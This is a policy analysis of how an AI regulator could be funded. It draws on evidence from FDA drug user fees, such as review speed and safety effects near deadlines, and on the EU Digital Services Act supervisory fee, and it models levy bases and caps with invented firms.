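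The report briefly discusses fees when it covers resources. It notes that fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024, suggests that a similar programme could work for frontier AI, and warns about regulatory capture. It doesn't propose a rate there or say which stage of the process would require a fee. None of the seven recommendations in its summary concerns funding.

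*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is even briefer on fees. It calls for an independent US agency that would license three activities: training large models, running large data centres, and building applications on licensed models. It says in one sentence that fees from regulated firms could fund the agency, as at the FDA, to "align incentives" and "ensure prompt regulatory action". It doesn't give a rate or say which licence would carry the fee. The choice of licence would greatly affect the budget, because only a handful of firms train frontier models but thousands build applications on them.

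When ControlAI refers to the FDA, it links to the agency's generic-drug programme. Under the terms Congress set in 2017, application fees supplied 33% of that programme's revenue, and most of the rest came from yearly charges on companies and factories. An AI agency funded the same way would get most of its money from a levy.

The stated aim of prompt action also fits awkwardly with the brief's call for the agency to prohibit superintelligent AI and shut down dangerous models. Drug companies pay for speed because a faster decision lets them sell sooner. An agency whose main job is to block AI systems when necessary needs enough time to decide whether to block them.

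### Few reviews, arriving unevenly

*Certified Safe* counts the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator could examine each one closely. But it would also make income less predictable for a regulator funded by review fees. If applications arrived independently and at random, the yearly total would typically vary by about 8 in either direction (12%) around an average of 66, and by 4 to 5 (22%) around an average of 20. The number of drug applications has varied more than random arrivals would explain, typically by about 20% between 2015 and 2024. The number of AI reviews probably would too, since developers often hurry to answer a rival's release and several models could arrive at once.

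AI reviews would also differ greatly in cost. Two fee levels are enough for drugs, partly because companies run their own clinical trials and the FDA mainly checks the results. If an AI agency did its own testing, one model might need a few weeks of standard tests and another months of work in a secure laboratory. A flat fee would make developers of simple models subsidise developers of the most dangerous ones.

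### Deciding which change needs a paid review

Most of the FDA's paperwork concerns drugs it has already approved. It accepted 128 new applications in fiscal 2024, but it handles more than 3,300 requests a year to change how existing drugs are used or made. Congress abolished the fee for these requests in 2017, so the yearly programme fee now helps pay for reviewing them.

AI developers change their products more often and in more ways than drug companies do. They can train a model further, connect it to new tools, loosen its safety filters or let it work for longer. Letting it work for longer can matter even if the model stays the same, as AISI's hacking tests with larger token allowances showed. A fee that applied only to newly trained models would not fund a review of such a change.

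Computing power is the easiest trigger to administer because developers can estimate in advance how much a training run will use. ControlAI would require a licence for any run above 10^25 operations. But the AI Now Institute points out that a model's risks depend heavily on how people use it, which a computing threshold does not measure.

Another option is to charge when a product goes on sale, as the FDA in effect does. The institute argues that that moment is harder to identify for AI, because many companies build systems for their own use or adapt models made by others. A developer might also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use among the main problems for an approval system.

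In principle, the most sensible trigger for a fee is a significant increase in what a model can do. ControlAI takes this approach for applications, with the agency automatically approving those substantially similar to ones it has already licensed. But someone has to test the model to find out whether its abilities have increased, and that test may be most of the review. If the agency does the test before charging, it needs another source of money to fund the testing. If developers decide for themselves, each has a financial reason to call its update minor.

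The FDA's medical-device programme offers a partial solution, because it charges different amounts for different changes. In fiscal 2024, a full application for a high-risk device cost $483,560, while a request to change an approved one could cost from about $34,000 to $387,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI agency could charge a small fee for a short screening test and a larger one if the results justified a full review. This would reduce the incentive to hide a change, but the agency would still earn more whenever it decided to require a full review.

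### Ten reviews, twenty or forty

An example shows how much the number of reviews matters. Suppose an AI agency has fixed costs of $70 million a year for staff, secure facilities and research, and each review costs a further $1.5 million. It expects 20 reviews a year, for a total cost of $100 million, so it sets the fee at $5 million per review. That is close to the fee for a drug application.

| Reviews in the year | Fee income | Total cost | Balance |
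|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 million | $85 million | $35 million short |
| 20 | $100 million | $100 million | Zero |
| 40 | $200 million | $130 million | $70 million surplus |

Each review brings in $5 million and adds $1.5 million to costs, so the agency's balance improves by $3.5 million for each review above 20 and worsens by the same amount for each review short of 20. An agency at risk of a shortfall therefore has a reason to classify more updates as new models. It also has a reason to work faster if developers are waiting, because the same staff can then handle more paid reviews.

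Faster testing is a particular problem for AI because stopping tests of a model early tends to underestimate what it can do. An agency under pressure to finish would therefore be more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to wrongly report one.

The drug programme limits this pull through its revenue target and its reserve rules. Under the same rules, the imaginary agency could hold a reserve of at most 14 weeks, or about $27 million, so most of the $70 million surplus would go back to developers as lower fees the following year. The minimum reserve of 10 weeks, or about $19 million, would cover only a little more than half of the shortfall at 10 reviews.

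If the agency instead adjusted the fee each year to cover its costs, the fee would rise when fewer developers applied. The agency would have to charge $8.5 million per review if it expected 10 reviews, but only $3.25 million if it expected 40. If testing were voluntary, the higher fee could drive away some of the remaining developers.

Even a stable fee could discourage voluntary testing. A developer that submits its model to CAISI already gives up staff time and risks an embarrassing result. With a fee, it would also pay for a service that its less careful rivals could skip. The largest developers could easily afford $5 million, since *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024. The charge would matter more to a small company, a university or a group that gives its model away. An agency could exempt them, as the FDA exempts some small companies,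 but it would have to recover the money from an already short list of payers.

Compulsory review would stop developers from skipping the test, but they could still delay a submission, combine several updates into one, or keep a model for internal use if the law covered only public release.

Suppose instead that the agency uses the FDA's actual split, so that yearly charges supply $80 million and review fees supply $20 million, or $1 million for each of the 20 expected reviews. With 10 reviews, the agency would have a surplus of $5 million, and with 40 it would be $10 million short. These swings are much smaller than before, and they run in the opposite direction because each extra review costs the agency $1.5 million but brings in only $1 million. A review fee works best when it covers only the extra cost of the review. If the fee were $1.5 million and another source covered the $70 million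 of fixed costs, the number of reviews would not affect the agency's balance.

### Work without an applicant

Much of the $70 million in the example would pay for work that no developer requests. The agency has to develop better tests before the next generation of models arrives. When an AI agent breaks into a government website, investigators have to start immediately, and no application fee covers their work. The agency also has to monitor models after their reviews, because a model can become more dangerous months later as users find new ways around its safeguards. It also needs to study models from developers that never apply, including foreign ones.

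The drug programme originally had the same gap. Its fees could pay only for work done between when an application arrived and when the agency decided on it. Congress later allowed fees to pay for advice during a drug's development and some safety monitoring after approval. In fiscal 2025, $10 million of fee money went to Sentinel, a system that searches health data for signs of harm from medical products. Fees still can't pay for research unrelated to drug review, most enforcement after approval, or checks on advertising for drugs already on sale. FDA employees have to record their hours so that the agency can separate the work fees may fund from its other work.

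An AI law could let the regulator spend fees on a broad range of activities from the start. But the broader the range, the less a developer's payment has to do with the review it asked for, and the harder it is to justify charging only the developers that apply for review.

Reviews would take different amounts of work, so hourly billing would suit them better than a flat fee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants and licence holders for the hours its staff spend on their reviews and inspections. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the $1.5 million review in the example would represent 5,000 hours of work, and a review that took twice as long would bring in twice as much. An AI agency could also bill a developer for investigating an accident, if the law allowed it. However, developers wouldn't know the exact cost in advance, and they would have a reason to argue for a narrower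 review because each extra question would add to the bill. The agency would also have less financial reason to finish quickly. It would need to charge separately for computing, which staff hours don't measure. Hourly bills also wouldn't cover general costs, which the nuclear regulator recovers largely through annual charges on licence holders.

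## What drug fees changed: review speed, priorities and safety

The FDA has spent fee money on drug reviews since 1993, so researchers have three decades of decisions to study. Reviews became much faster, largely because the fees paid for more reviewers. The evidence on safety is more limited, and the best of it concerns the review deadlines introduced with the fees.

### Faster reviews

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) tracked the median time from application to approval over the programme's first nine years. In the table, priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be a real advance on existing treatments, and biological products include gene therapies.

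| Year of approval | Standard drugs | Priority drugs | Biological products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 1995 | 18 months | 5 months | 32 months |
| 1998 | 13 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2001 | 14 months | 6 months | 22 months |

Approval times for biological products vary from year to year partly because the FDA approves so few of them. For other drugs, approval times had stopped falling by 1998. Times for standard drugs with a new active ingredient then rose, from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 months in 2000 and 2001.

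Companies waited longer for approval partly because the FDA could meet a deadline without approving the drug. It could send the company a letter listing the remaining problems, which the company then had to fix before resubmitting. The share of standard applications approved at the first attempt fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

The change is larger over a longer period. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 fee law and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. The share of new drugs that went through at least one expedited route also rose, from 49% in the earliest period to 74% in the latest, and a simple comparison of periods can't separate the effect of these routes from the effect of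 fees.

Neither set of figures shows whether reviews were already speeding up before 1992. GAO's begins in 1993, and Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues give a single median for the twelve years before the law. Some of the fall in review times may well have begun earlier, since the FDA adopted rules in 1988 to help drugs for life-threatening diseases reach approval. The 1993 figure also makes the later improvement look bigger than it was. A drug approved that year after a 27-month wait was submitted in 1990 or 1991, so its review time reflects the old backlog.

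Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) came closer to isolating the effect of fees. They studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, which let them compare years when taxpayers paid for all the reviewers with years when industry paid for some. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff, and the amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than its source.

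Fees paid for most of the new staff, so the trade press went too far in reporting this finding as proof that the fee programme had no impact on approval times (Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003)). Between 1993 and 2001, the FDA's drug review workforce grew from about 1,300 to about 2,300. At 3.3 months per 100 staff, those 1,000 extra posts would have cut 33 months from a 27-month review, so the figure can't apply to all of them. Even so, the study suggests that Congress could have achieved much of the same speed with ordinary appropriations if it had been willing to pay.

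### Withdrawals before and after the fee law

Critics feared that faster reviews would let more dangerous drugs through. GAO tested this by counting how many new drugs approved before and after fees began were later withdrawn from the US market for safety reasons. Of the 193 drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before fees, 6 were withdrawn (3.1%), compared with 9 of the 259 approved in the next eight years (3.5%). At the earlier rate, 8 drugs in the later group would have been withdrawn, about one fewer than the actual number.

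The withdrawal rate looks more alarming over shorter periods. It was 1.6% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.3% for those approved from 1997 to 2000. But it was also 4.4% for drugs approved from 1985 to 1988, before the fees existed. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support a conclusion. GAO accepted that small numbers made the rate volatile but kept its finding that withdrawals had risen.

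Withdrawals are also a poor measure of a regulator's mistakes. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer alternatives. Much of the harm from the diet drug Pondimin came from its use in a combination that the FDA had never approved. GAO's figures may also miss some drugs approved in 1999 or 2000 that later proved dangerous, because those drugs had been on the market for only a year or two when GAO counted.

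Public Citizen's *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* treated the GAO report as confirmation of what the group had long argued. It also cited the group's 1998 survey, in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed the approval of 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that fees were to blame. Reviewers and their managers probably disagreed before 1992 too, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison.

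### Approvals just before the deadline

After 1992 the FDA had target dates for its decisions, so researchers could compare drugs approved shortly before those dates with drugs approved at other times, instead of comparing two eras.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published such a comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline, against 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

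The FDA disputed the data and the interpretation. Janet Woodcock, its head of drugs, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse approval. FDA staff also found errors in the study's list of warnings. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, replied that the FDA had missed some too, and put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

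The corrections narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Those percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful would change the ratio a good deal.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question using more years of data and more measures of harm, including safety alerts. The FDA had faced no time limits on these reviews in the two decades before 1992. Once it did, approvals clustered just before the target dates, and these had higher rates of later safety problems.

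The paper also proposes that looming deadlines cut short the work FDA staff do near the end of a review, when they settle the wording of the label and decide how to manage the drug's known risks. Data on meetings of the FDA's advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, suggested that this happened. If so, the FDA might still have approved the same drug without the deadline, but with clearer warnings for doctors.

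Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would bunch near the deadline even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and a reviewer's private doubts about a drug are not in the data. The evidence that deadlines made the FDA's decisions worse is therefore good but not conclusive, though the evidence that they changed the timing of those decisions is very strong.

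### Lives saved and lives lost

Even if deadlines caused some harm, faster access to good drugs could outweigh it. The economists Philipson and Sun reported that faster reviews under the fee laws were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, because patients got new treatments sooner and companies had longer to sell them before the patents ran out. They put the cost of reduced safety at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion at most, counting all the harm from nine withdrawn drugs, up to 55,600 lost years of life, and valuing each year at $100,000 to $300,000. On these figures, even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the cost.

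But the answer depends heavily on how many people the withdrawn drugs killed. The economists estimated 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Most side effects go unreported, and the FDA warns against using these reports to work out how common a harm is. Medical records from a large Californian health plan suggest that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks across the country, 44% of them fatal. At the economists' own values for a year of life, those deaths would cost between $32 billion and $232 billion, and even the lower figure slightly exceeds the highest estimate of the benefits.

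An FDA official dismissed the higher death toll as the product of a model full of assumptions. It is also unknown whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a longer review, so it may be wrong to attribute those deaths to the fee laws. Still, if one widely used product can reverse the result, an average over many approvals is a poor guide to whether faster reviews are worth the risk.

### The payment, the deadlines and the bargaining

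Under the 1992 law, companies began to pay fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, and industry gained a regular role in negotiating the agency's goals. Any of these changes could lower the quality of decisions, and each would need a different remedy.

The deadline studies are the most useful here because every drug they compare from the fee years went through the same paid programme. Payment alone therefore can't explain a difference between drugs approved near the deadline and those approved at other times. Such a difference suggests that the deadline itself is the cause, and a deadline could do the same damage at a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers.

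Evidence that payment alone corrupts decisions is much weaker. Big companies do get faster approvals, but not necessarily because the FDA is rewarding its largest customers. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) analysed 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They attributed the advantage mainly to the FDA knowing frequent applicants better and favouring the first drugs to treat a disease.

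This doesn't rule out a subtler effect: staff may come to see the whole industry as a client and give every company the benefit of the doubt. That would be very hard to detect, because the FDA has collected fees since 1992 and there is no similar group of American drugs reviewed without them since then. Some applicants pay nothing, but they are mostly small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases, so their products also differ in other ways.

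The effect of industry's part in the negotiations is even harder to isolate, because the negotiations produced the deadlines. Congress could have imposed the same dates without consulting companies, and the rush before them would presumably have been just as bad. The bargaining did visibly change how FDA staff spent their time. The goals agreed in 1997 required the agency to answer a company's meeting request within 14 days and hold the most important meetings within 60. Companies made 1,471 such requests in 2001. According to GAO, a typical meeting during clinical trials involved 17 reviewers, and a full one took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. The upper figure is about a third of one reviewer's working year.

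Those meetings may have prevented badly designed trials, which would be good for patients as well as companies. But they also took up reviewers' time, and FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the goals. Staff who reviewed biological products spent about 12 days a year on training, while the agency recommended 20. Turnover was also high, with about 14% of the FDA's mathematical statisticians leaving each year from 1998 to 2000, compared with about 4% at each of two other federal health agencies, though higher industry pay was one of the reasons.

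Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2017), in *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding*, reviewed the drug-fee programme's first 25 years and concluded that fees had sped up approvals at an agency that Congress funded inadequately. According to Corporations and Health's *Growing Drug Industry Influence on FDA* (2017), they also thought the arrangement had fundamentally changed how the FDA deals with industry and might let more unsafe or ineffective products through. Their review gathers earlier evidence and does not separate the effect of payment from the effect of deadlines. In ProPublica's *FDA repays industry by rushing risky drugs to market*, Avorn called the dynamic created by a paying relationship unhealthy.

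David Kessler, who ran the FDA when the fees began, told POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, that the fees had made the agency stronger "on balance" but that "subtle biases" could creep in. Michael Carome of Public Citizen told the same group that the agency now leaned towards protecting industry's interests. Sidney Wolfe, who founded Carome's research group and was one of the programme's best-known critics, thought that changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with the programme probably mattered as well as the money. His view seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far.

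### Staff and money moved towards reviews

Fees also affected parts of the FDA unrelated to new drugs. Between 1992 and 2000, the make-up of the agency's workforce changed while its total size stayed nearly the same.

| | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on drug and biological reviews | 1,277 | 2,346 |
| Staff on everything else | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Spending on drug and biological reviews | $120 million | $315 million |
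| Spending on everything else | $606 million | $782 million |

"Everything else" includes food safety and medical devices. The FDA inspected device manufacturers less often and stopped routinely inspecting makers of lower-risk products.

Part of the cause was the minimum that the FDA had to spend on drug reviews from public money. Officials couldn't be sure how much they had spent until the year was over, and falling short would have cut off the fees and forced them to lay off reviewers, so they overspent every year to be safe. The excess came to about $107 million between 1993 and 2001. A bigger cause, largely unrelated to fees, was that Congress ordered pay rises for federal staff without giving the FDA the money for them, which cost the agency about $250 million between 1994 and 2001. Because fees protected drug reviews, the resulting cuts fell on the other programmes.

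In 2002, Congress relaxed the minimum by letting the FDA fall up to 5% short without shutting down the programme. A shortfall of more than 3% would reduce the fees the FDA could collect in a later year.

The original law restricted fees to reviewing applications, so they couldn't fund monitoring for harm once a drug was on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. Many clinical trials involve a few thousand people at most, so rare side effects often appear only after approval, usually within two or three years.

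The 2002 renewal let the FDA spend fees on safety monitoring for the first two years after approval, or three years for drugs with greater risks. The agency planned to hire 100 people and spend about $71 million on this over five years. That was roughly $14 million a year, about 8% of what it expected to spend from fees in 2002. The change applied only to drugs approved under the new law, so it did not cover Vioxx, which had been on the market since 1999.

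### The fight over fees since 2025

Opposition to the fees now comes from inside the government as well as from consumer groups. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a panel set up by President Trump and chaired by his health secretary, proposed ending them because of the risk of "corporate capture". That is a sharp change from an earlier Trump administration proposal, under which fees would have covered the full cost of reviews. Pink Sheet's *100% User Fees* reported that companies could afford the full cost but worried about how paying it would look.

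*The case for scrapping user fees* (2025), from the biotechnology publication BioCentury, argued that taxpayers should pay for all regulation of medical products. It pointed out that the first fees were a temporary fix for a backlog, and compared fee programmes to a gas that expands to fill any available space. It also conceded that their main advantage is shielding the FDA from an unreliable Congress.

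Lawyers at Womble Bond Dickinson argued for keeping the fees in *The Cost of Free* (National Law Review, 2025). They noted that the commission had offered no other source of money. They expected that without one there would be staff cuts, longer reviews and less advice for companies, with small firms suffering most. To limit undue influence, they favored stricter conflict-of-interest rules and more openness.

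The lawyers are right about the scale of the problem. To replace the drug fees alone, Congress would have to raise the FDA's appropriation for salaries and expenses by nearly 40% and keep it there every year. Abolishing the fees also might not prevent the harm. If deadlines cause most of it, a taxpayer-funded FDA with the same deadlines would make the same mistakes. Congress could instead relax the deadlines and keep the fees.

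Meanwhile, the same administration has negotiated another five years of fees. The current authority expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA published a proposed agreement for fiscal 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), it would:

- lower the programme's base revenue by $48.3 million, mainly through savings on administration;
- set money aside to bring staffing back to its 2025 level;
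- reduce the maximum reserve and end a special adjustment for hiring;
- halve the application fee for drugs with at least one early-stage trial in the United States, if that trial began after October 1, 2027;
- limit the small-business waiver to American companies.

Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, a column on the drug industry, called the deal the first in thirty years to get shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring. The promise to restore staffing follows cuts in April 2025, when the FDA eliminated about 3,500 posts, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Steady fee income did not protect the agency's staff from cuts by the executive branch. The discounts for American trials and firms also show that a government can use fees to pursue industrial policy.

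Under one proposed commitment, the FDA would give companies its comments on a drug's label one to two months before the target date. This could help if Carpenter and colleagues are right that rushed work on labels causes much of the harm linked to deadlines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) welcomed the change because it would spare companies late surprises. But reviewers still need to be free to raise new concerns if a worrying result turns up late.

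The Chamber, which represents American businesses, also credits the programme with changing where new medicines are first approved. It says 70% used to reach other countries first, while about 70% now win their first approval in the United States. It wants Congress to renew the programme well before the deadline, since a lapse could delay treatments for patients with no alternative. The risk is real because many salaries depend on renewal, with fees paying for 3,351 staff in fiscal 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*.

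The FDA took public comments until October 16, 2026, and must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. Democrats won the November elections and will control that Congress. An FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect renewal of the user fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs expects the new majority to defend the FDA's normal procedures more firmly, but thinks the industry will still have to help get the bill passed.

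### What carries over to AI

The finding about staff should apply to almost any regulator. An agency that reviews AI models will work faster with more qualified staff, whoever pays them. The drug programme is therefore good evidence for funding a regulator properly, but much weaker evidence that the money has to come from the firms under review.

Deadlines could do more damage in AI regulation than they have in drug regulation. A rushed FDA reviewer still has the results of finished clinical trials. An AI regulator that had to cut its own tests short would lose evidence as well as time to think. A developer could also gain by giving the regulator access late. To limit these risks, the regulator could start the review clock only when its staff have everything they need, and stop it when a result makes more tests necessary.

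The early restriction on safety monitoring would be a worse mistake for AI too, because developers keep changing their models after the first review.

The benefits of speed are harder to carry over to AI. Philipson and Sun's estimate is based on gains to patients who got treatment sooner and to companies that sold more under patent. Delaying an AI model can also do harm, for instance if the model would have helped doctors or found flaws in software. But most customers can keep using the previous model while they wait, unlike patients whose disease has no treatment.

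Unlike a bad drug, which mainly injures the people who take it, a dangerous AI model can also injure people who have never used it. A manufacturer can stop selling a drug, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

Drug regulators also have far more past decisions to learn from. Carpenter's corrected comparison used 314 approvals over 13 years, and its result still depended on a couple of dozen cases. At 20 reviews a year, an AI regulator would need almost 16 years to collect that many, and by then reviews of the earliest models would be of little use for judging the newest. It will have to decide how long a safe review takes before it has such statistics.

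## Levying large developers: who pays, on what base and up to what limit

A levy gives a regulator a steadier income than review fees, but it shifts disputes to how the charge is designed. Legislators have to decide which firms must pay, what to base the charge on, whether to fix the rate or the total raised, whether to cap any one firm's bill, and who checks the figures.

### Fixing the rate or fixing the total

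The levy base is the quantity that determines each firm's bill, such as its revenue, its profit or its spending on computing. A legislature can name a percentage of the base and accept whatever sum comes in:

payment = rate × firm's base

Or it can use apportionment, as the FDA does, and divide a fixed total among the payers:

payment = total cost × firm's base ÷ sum of all firms' bases

Suppose a regulator needs $100 million a year and the firms that fund it have a combined revenue of $100 billion. In the first year, a fixed levy of 0.1% of revenue charges each firm the same amount as apportioning the $100 million by revenue. If combined revenue then doubles, the fixed levy raises $200 million, whether or not the regulator can use it, while apportionment still raises $100 million. If revenue instead falls by 30%, the fixed levy leaves the regulator $30 million short, while apportionment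 collects the full amount from firms with less revenue.

AI revenue changes much faster than this. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Under a fixed-rate levy, the company's payments would have grown about twelvefold. The cost of testing models is growing too, but there is no reason to expect it to keep pace with sales.

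Apportionment is therefore the safer method for AI, provided that someone other than the regulator approves the total. An agency that sets its own budget and divides it among firms that can't refuse has little reason to economise. Apportionment also creates conflict between firms, because the others have to pay whatever one firm avoids, whereas under a fixed rate the regulator bears that loss.

### Four invented firms

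The choice of levy base can matter more than the size of the budget. The four firms below are invented, and their regulator needs $100 million a year. Firm A is the market leader, and Firm D is a recent entrant spending heavily on computing before it has many customers.

| Firm | Revenue | Computing spend | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $40 billion | −$20 billion |
| B | $30 billion | $25 billion | −$5 billion |
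| C | $8 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |
| D | $2 billion | $15 billion | +$1 billion |

Firms C and D can report a profit despite spending more on computing than they earn in revenue if, for example, they have large gains on investments or spread the cost of new chips over several years. Their yearly bills would be:

| Firm | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing spend | 0.05% of net income |
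|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25 million | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| B | $25 million | $30 million | $25 million | Nothing |
| C | $25 million | $8 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| D | $25 million | $2 million | $15 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $5.5 million |

Splitting the levy equally would cost Firm D 1.25% of its revenue and Firm A about 0.04%. Basing the levy on computing instead of revenue would save Firm A $20 million and multiply Firm D's bill by more than seven.

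In the last column, 0.05% is a ceiling on each firm's bill, and the regulator collects only $5.5 million. Firms A and B earn 90% of the revenue but pay nothing because they lose money.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that this could happen in practice. The company reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter on its $17 billion of revenue, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. Anthropic would therefore have owed a levy on quarterly operating profit in the spring but not in the summer, though its models needed no less oversight.

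At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over a full year. A levy of 0.02% on that revenue would raise $13.6 million from Anthropic alone, more than CAISI's appropriation for 2026.

Basing the levy on profit is reasonable for small businesses, because it ties the charge to a company's means and spares loss-making start-ups a bill that could put some of them out of business. The argument is much less persuasive for a developer that loses money because it has chosen to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing. Firm A's $60 million bill under a revenue levy would equal 0.15% of its computing spend.

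Under a levy based on profit, similar developers would also pay very different amounts. Google's AI laboratory belongs to a group with large advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent. If the levy were based on group profits, Google could pay tens of millions for oversight of a model while a rival with an equally capable model paid nothing.

### The EU's profit cap

Since 2023, the European Commission has charged a levy, called a "supervisory fee", that is capped according to the payer's profit. The fee is part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission enforces the Act against platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

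The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation. Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the sum among the services according to their users. A service with 45 to 55 million users has a weight of 1, and every further 10 million users add 0.2, so a service with 100 million has a weight of 2. The Commission also counts the days on which a service was subject to the rules:

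service's share = total cost × (weight × fraction of the year) ÷ sum of the same product for all services

The cap then limits each company's bill to 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. The Commission moves any excess to the companies still below their caps, using the same weights, and repeats this until it has assigned all the costs.

All four firms in the example would reach their caps with $94.5 million still to assign. The EU's method works because some of the payers are among the most profitable companies in the world. For their caps to cover the €54.8 million that the Commission charged in 2025, the payers needed combined profits of at least €110 billion.

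A cap based on revenue would be more dependable. Suppose the four firms paid by computing spend, but none could owe more than 0.2% of its revenue. Firm D's bill would fall from $15 million to $4 million and Firm C's from $20 million to $16 million. Firms A and B would cover the $15 million difference, bringing their bills to about $49 million and $31 million, and the regulator would still get its $100 million.

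### What the EU fee has raised

The sums below come from three European Commission documents: the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its 2026 successor of the same title, and the *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026), which contains the plan for the next levy.

| Year of the charge | Year of the costs | Sum charged | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
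| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2 million | €45.8 million |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million | €42.6 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million | Not yet reported |
| 2026 | 2027 | €42.9 million (planned) | Not yet known |

The companies pay by December 31 for the coming year, so the Commission has the money before it needs to spend it. It recruited 80 people in 2025, but later than planned, and spent about a quarter less than it had collected. It can't keep the €15.7 million surplus, so it will deduct it from the €58.5 million it expects supervision to cost in 2027, which will lower the companies' bill.

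The fee has supported rapid growth in staff. The equivalent of 81 full-time staff worked on these tasks in 2024 and 138 in 2025, and the Commission plans for 270 in 2027. CAISI's appropriation hardly changed over a similar period. The fee is still modest for the companies the Commission supervises, averaging about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services in 2025.

Individual fees varied widely around the average. Alphabet, Google's parent, reportedly owed €22.1 million of the first bill, Meta €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million, according to Bloomberg figures in The Verge Today. Amazon and X were likely to pay nothing because of the profit cap. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports Meta's complaint that loss-making companies pay nothing even if they have more users or create a lot of work for regulators.

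Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but later events support its point. In December 2025, X became the first company the Commission fined under the Act. Commission staff had been investigating X for the previous two years, but it reportedly contributed nothing to their first budget.

A frontier developer may soon be in the same position. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and the extra duties begin in January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Under the timetable in the fee rules, OpenAI would owe its first payment at the end of 2027. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, which would give it a weight of about 3.2 if the scale continues in the same steps. But the cap would depend on OpenAI's worldwide profit or loss for 2026. If the company reports a loss,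 its fee will be zero, and other platforms will pay for supervising ChatGPT.

### The dispute over counting users

The Commission had trouble finding out how many users each platform had because the companies counted differently and some treated their figures as confidential. For the first bills, in 2023, it therefore used data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. TikTok went to court, arguing that the Commission should have used the numbers the companies had reported.

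In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court largely sided with the Commission on the substance. The Commission could use a common method and outside data to count users, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But the court annulled TikTok's fee because the Commission had described the method only in an annex to its individual decisions. The user count was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can object to before it takes effect.

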